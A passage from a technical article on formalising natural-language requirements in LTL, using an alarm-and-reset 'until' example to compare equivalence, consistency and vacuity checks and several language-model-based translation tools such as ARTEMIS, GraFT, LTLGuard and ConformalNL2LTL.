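The third question can't help to choose between the formulas, since all three let the arm move at once. The reason is visible if one unrolls weak until by a single state:

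s W r = r ∨ (s ∧ X (s W r))

A reset in the same state as the alarm satisfies the left half, so the arm never has to stop. An author who finds this unacceptable needs a formula without that half:

G (a → (s ∧ X (s W r)))

Now the arm must hold still in the alarm state, and only a later reset can release it. But the alarm may still be on when the operator presses reset. On {a, s} {a, s, r} { } { } …, the weak formula is true and the new one is false, because the second alarm state requires another reset before the arm can move. That is probably right for a machine that should stay still while the danger lasts. Otherwise, the rule should start only when the alarm comes on, as with the horn and its acknowledgement.

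### What software can check

Several kinds of check can support this process:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | Two formulas | "Equivalent", or a trace on which they differ |
| Distinguishing traces | Several candidates and a person's verdicts on traces | The candidates that fit the verdicts |
| Back-translation | One formula | An English sentence or a diagram |
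| Consistency | All the formulas in a specification | A trace that satisfies them all, or a group that conflicts |
| Vacuity | A formula and a model of the system | A warning if the formula holds for a trivial reason |

Two formulas φ and ψ differ if some trace satisfies

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

An automata library such as Spot can build an automaton that accepts exactly these traces and then search it for one. The search always ends, because LTL satisfiability is decidable. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, as *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) notes, so known methods can take exponentially longer as formulas grow. A single requirement is normally short enough for the search to be practical.

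Equivalence checking is most useful for removing duplicates. A language model might write the weak formula once as `G (a → (s W r))` and once as `G (a → (s U (r ∨ G s)))`. These are equivalent, so nobody needs to choose between them. The engineer can also add known facts to the query. If an operator presses reset at the start of every shift, then `G F r` holds, which makes the strong and weak formulas equivalent and the first question unnecessary.

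The check can't show that either formula is right. If two translators both read "until" as strong, the library will confirm that their formulas are equivalent.

### Choosing between many candidates

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou et al., 2026) describes an earlier tool, LTLTalk, that asks the user to choose between candidate formulas by judging example traces. It takes the two most likely candidates and runs the query used for equivalence checking to find a trace that satisfies one but not the other. The user then accepts or rejects the trace. Each answer removes at least one candidate, so n candidates can take up to n − 1 traces.

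The ARTEMIS system considers all the remaining candidates at once and looks for a trace that about half of them accept. Accepting or rejecting that trace removes about half of the candidates. One test requirement is that an autopilot must "latch" a pull-up when a sensor exceeds its limits, without specifying when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts. The language model produced nine readings of that phrase, and in the paper's example three traces are enough to select one.

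ARTEMIS also keeps the traces small by splitting the sentence into parts and generating separate traces for each. A user judging the pull-up sees only whether the aircraft is pulling up, not the state of the sensors or the pilot. Before judging the traces, the user has to confirm that the parts together contain everything in the original sentence.

On requirements from five safety-critical datasets, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier systems. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced checking effort by an average factor of 2.52. The halving fails if no trace satisfies more than one candidate, because a rejected trace then removes only one. Mendoza and colleagues show that such sets become rare as n grows if every possible set counts equally, but the formulas a model writes for one sentence are hardly a random set. People may also need more traces than the theory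 suggests. Beginners in Prasad and colleagues' study took a median of eight traces for three candidates.

The most important gap is the run in which alarm and reset coincide. The three alarm formulas agree on it, so a tool that generates only distinguishing traces will never show it. Traces generated from the chosen formula alone can reveal an error that all three share. Mendoza and colleagues criticise this kind of simulation because it doesn't separate candidates directly, but it is a good last step once one candidate is left, especially for runs where two events happen together.

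Tools that compare monitors can also miss differences between readings. *The Power of Reframing* (2026) describes LLMon, which has a language model write program code for several readings of a requirement, searches for traces on which the programs give different verdicts, and puts the readings into words so that the user can choose. For the alarm rule, a monitor that reports only irreparable violations gives the same verdicts on all finite runs for the strong and weak formulas, because a reset could always come in the next state. Comparing two such monitors would therefore never reveal the difference. The comparison needs infinite traces, or monitors that treat the end of a run as final.

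### Translating the formula back into English

The usual alternative to traces is to have someone read the formula, or its parts as in nl2spec. Mendoza and colleagues think that reading a formula can be as hard as writing one, although practice with the LTL Tutor may help. Back-translation gives the reader English instead of symbols. For the strong formula, software might produce "Whenever the alarm is on, the arm stays still until an operator resets it". The author will approve this because it is almost the original sentence, but the weak formula would probably produce the same text, so the approval doesn't show which formula the author wants.

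Translating the English back into LTL doesn't catch a wrong reading either. If the software turns U into "until" and "until" into U, it will recover the original formula whether or not that formula was right.

A better back-translation avoids the word "until". The strong formula becomes "After every alarm, an operator must eventually reset the arm, and the arm must be still in every state before that". The weak formula becomes "After every alarm, the arm may move only once an operator has reset it; a reset need not come". The back-translation of the formula without a G has to include "if the alarm is on at the very start", because "if there is an alarm" sounds like a rule for every alarm. Even a plain back-translation is good at exposing swapped events and wrong names.

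### Contradictions and empty passes

A consistency check finds the wrong "until" only if another requirement conflicts with it. Suppose no operator works at night, so the specification for the night shift contains `G ¬r`. The strong formula and `G ¬r` are still consistent, because a night without an alarm satisfies both. If the engineer adds `F a` ("there will be an alarm"), no trace satisfies all three formulas, but some trace would if the weak formula replaced the strong one. A few formulas like `F a` are therefore worth adding just for the check, so that a specification can't pass merely because nothing happens.

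Synthesis software applies a stricter test. The strong formula fails it even without a night shift, because the arm cannot prevent alarms or press its own reset button.

Vacuity checks are better at finding a missing G. One common method replaces part of the formula with "false" and tests whether the system still passes. The first-state formula becomes `a → false`, which is equivalent to `¬a`. Every run that starts without an alarm satisfies it, so if the model always starts that way, the software warns that the rule about the arm made no difference. The weak formula becomes `G ¬a`, which fails if the model contains an alarm, so there is no warning. But the strong formula triggers no warning either, and neither does any other wrong formula that has some effect.

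### Writing in controlled English

Instead of checking a formula afterwards, an organisation can restrict the English. In NASA's FRET, writers use a language called FRETish, whose phrases have fixed meanings. A requirement has up to six fields, of which the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. The alarm rule could be:

Upon alarm the arm shall until reset satisfy still

According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), a requirement's meaning depends on the choice of scope (8 options), condition (2) and timing (10). Each of the 160 combinations has its own formula template. These choices determine which template the software uses, so it can't omit a G that the template contains.

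The writer can still misunderstand a phrase. "Upon alarm" starts the rule when the alarm comes on, while "whenever alarm" starts it in every state where the alarm is on. "Until" has one fixed meaning for every requirement, so a writer who expects it to treat a missing reset differently will produce a requirement that is valid FRETish but wrong.

A 2022 tutorial by NASA contains what looks like an example. The original requirement is that an autopilot "shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected". The FRETish version is:

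if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude

In FRETish, "if" means the same as "upon", and "always" after either trigger means "from then on". Under this reading, the autopilot has to hold its altitude for the rest of the flight, even after the pilot has switched the mode off. If h means that altitude hold is selected and m means that the autopilot is maintaining altitude, the trace {h, m} {h, m} { } { } … satisfies the English sentence but violates the FRETish one. Putting the condition after "always satisfy", as in the safer version of the fire-door rule, would restore the original meaning.

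Some features of FRET could expose such a mistake. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, lists English explanations, diagrams of the exact meaning and interactive simulation of the formulas. According to NASA slides, the tool also checks requirements for consistency. A diagram would probably help most with the autopilot requirement, because it can show that the duty continues after the mode has ended, which is not clear from the sentence.

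Controlled English limits what people can express because each requirement can have only one scope and one timing. A sentence with two deadlines, or with one "until" inside another, has to be split into several requirements or doesn't fit at all. This limit may not matter much, since every requirement in the evaluation of ARTEMIS fitted the fields, and Mendoza and colleagues think exceptions are rare. The ready-made patterns of Dwyer and colleagues involve a similar trade-off.

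The effort of writing structured input may be the bigger drawback. English, Simon and colleagues (2025) object in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* that such input puts an undue burden on users without a technical background. ARTEMIS reduces this burden by having a language model write the FRETish, so the user only has to judge the result.

### Forcing a model to write valid formulas

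GraFT, a system by English and colleagues, ensures that every finished formula is grammatical. A language model writes a formula one token at a time and normally scores every token in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in a comparable translator. At each step, GraFT uses the grammar of temporal logic to find the tokens that may come next, at most 20, and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. It does this during both training and translation.

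GraFT also changes how the software replaces phrases with placeholders. In one test, a GPT model rewriting a sentence to insert placeholders dropped the word "eventually", so it never reached the translator. GraFT uses a smaller model to label each word as part of a proposition or not, which leaves the words outside the propositions in place.

With 2,000 training examples, accuracy was nearly perfect on three sets of robot commands, but these contain only 39 to 188 different formulas each. When English and colleagues left one set out of the training data, the results on that set were much worse:

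| Test set | Included in training | Left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CW | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| GLTL | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Navigation | 99.1% | 21.2% |

Almost four fifths of the formulas in the bottom right cell were grammatical but wrong. The paper reports an average improvement of 14.06 percentage points over NL2TL in these tests, but that average includes the sets the models had trained on. For the sets left out of training, the improvement is about 9 points.

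All three alarm formulas are valid LTL, so a grammar can't be used to tell which one is intended. GraFT's grammar doesn't include weak until, so the model would have to express it using other operators.

### LTLGuard and contradictions

LTLGuard, by Andresel and colleagues, is designed for small open models that a company can run on its own computers. It restricts the model to valid syntax, gives it similar examples and returns error messages from a parser. It then tests whether the formulas can all be true together and, if they can't, shows the engineer a conflicting group.

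The researchers switched the parts on and off in a test with 70 requirements. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest of the four models:

| Set-up | Valid syntax | Right meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| Grammar in the prompt | 57.1% | 34.2% |
| Grammar in the prompt, forced syntax | 97.1% | 50.0% |
| The same, with similar examples | 95.7% | 75.7% |
| Forced syntax, examples and parser messages | 97.1% | 78.6% |

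Including the grammar in the prompt had made the formulas less likely to be valid and less likely to have the right meaning. Forcing the output to follow the syntax reversed the loss in validity but did not fully reverse the loss in meaning. The large gain in meaning came with the examples, so the system depends on having seen something similar. On the 36 nl2spec sentences, it scored 75.0% with overlapping examples in its library and 50.0% without them, or 63.9% if other plausible readings also counted as correct.

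The consistency check found a conflict between "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". When Andresel and colleagues reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as `G ¬request` instead of `G ¬granted`. The check again reported a conflict, but this time because `G ¬request` contradicts the third requirement. An engineer who looked only at the verdict would have missed the mistranslation. Without the third requirement, the check would have found no conflict, because a trace with no requests satisfies the other two formulas.

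For "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which made the conflict disappear.

LTLGuard doesn't catch a formula that is consistent but has the wrong meaning. For "p and q should not be both true", it produced `¬(p ∧ q)`, which applies only to the first state. The formula is syntactically valid and satisfiable, so it passes both checks. Rewording the requirement can sometimes expose such an error. In another test, the system translated "Every message is eventually delivered" correctly but turned "No message is left undelivered" into `G delivered`. Checking the two translations for equivalence would reveal the disagreement, even if nobody knew the right formula.

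### What a 95% guarantee covers

ConformalNL2LTL, by Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, is the only one of the three systems with a guarantee about meaning. The user chooses a success rate, such as 95%, and the system builds the formula symbol by symbol:

1. It asks GPT-4o ten times for the next operator or proposition and counts how often each answer appears.
2. It keeps every answer whose share of the valid replies reaches a threshold. If only one is left, it adds that answer to the formula.
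3. If several are left, it repeats the step with DeepSeek-V3 and keeps the answers that both models support.
4. If there are still several, a person chooses. If the correct answer isn't among them, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's confidence into sets of answers with a known error rate. For each of 200 tasks with known formulas, the researchers recorded the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. A task's score is 1 minus that share, so a high score means that at least one model gave a correct symbol a small share. For a 95% target, they use the 191st lowest score, because 201 × 0.95 rounds up to 191. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps every symbol with a share of at least 0.2.

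The resulting theorem is that a translation is correct with a probability of at least 95%. This is an average over many tasks, not a statement about one formula, and an unusual type of sentence could fail much more often. The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the 200 calibration tasks, and each is drawn independently.
- The settings, such as the number of queries, stay the same.
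- The person who helps picks the correct symbol whenever it is among the options.
- The reference formulas define what "correct" means.

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on tasks like those used for calibration, which were about moving, carrying and photographing things, and on tasks about communication, interaction with people and exploration:

| Target | Success, similar tasks | Needed a person | Success, other tasks | Needed a person |
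| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On similar tasks, the results match the targets apart from small random deviations. Always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer was correct on 87.4% of tasks from the same collection. On the other tasks, the first assumption fails, so the guarantee no longer holds. With a 99% target, the system got 15.5% of these tasks wrong but asked for help on only 6%.

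Many of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets. GPT-4o translated an order to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there as `F (monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument`. The correct formula is `F (monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument)`. The wrong version requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. A consistency check would catch this if the specification also included the robot's starting position.

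The assumption about reference formulas matters most for "until". In one delivery task, a robot must avoid a region until it reaches a certain street. The reference formula uses strong until, so the robot has to visit that street even if the delivery doesn't take it there. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that people may read the same task differently, and that the guarantee holds only for the reading of whoever supplied the calibration formulas.

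If the person who labels the calibration tasks wrote U for every "until", the system would probably translate the alarm rule as `G (a → (s U r))`, and this would count as correct under the 95% guarantee. A higher target wouldn't help. The labeler has to decide for each "until" whether the end event must happen, and asking about the reset that never comes is a simple way to make them decide.
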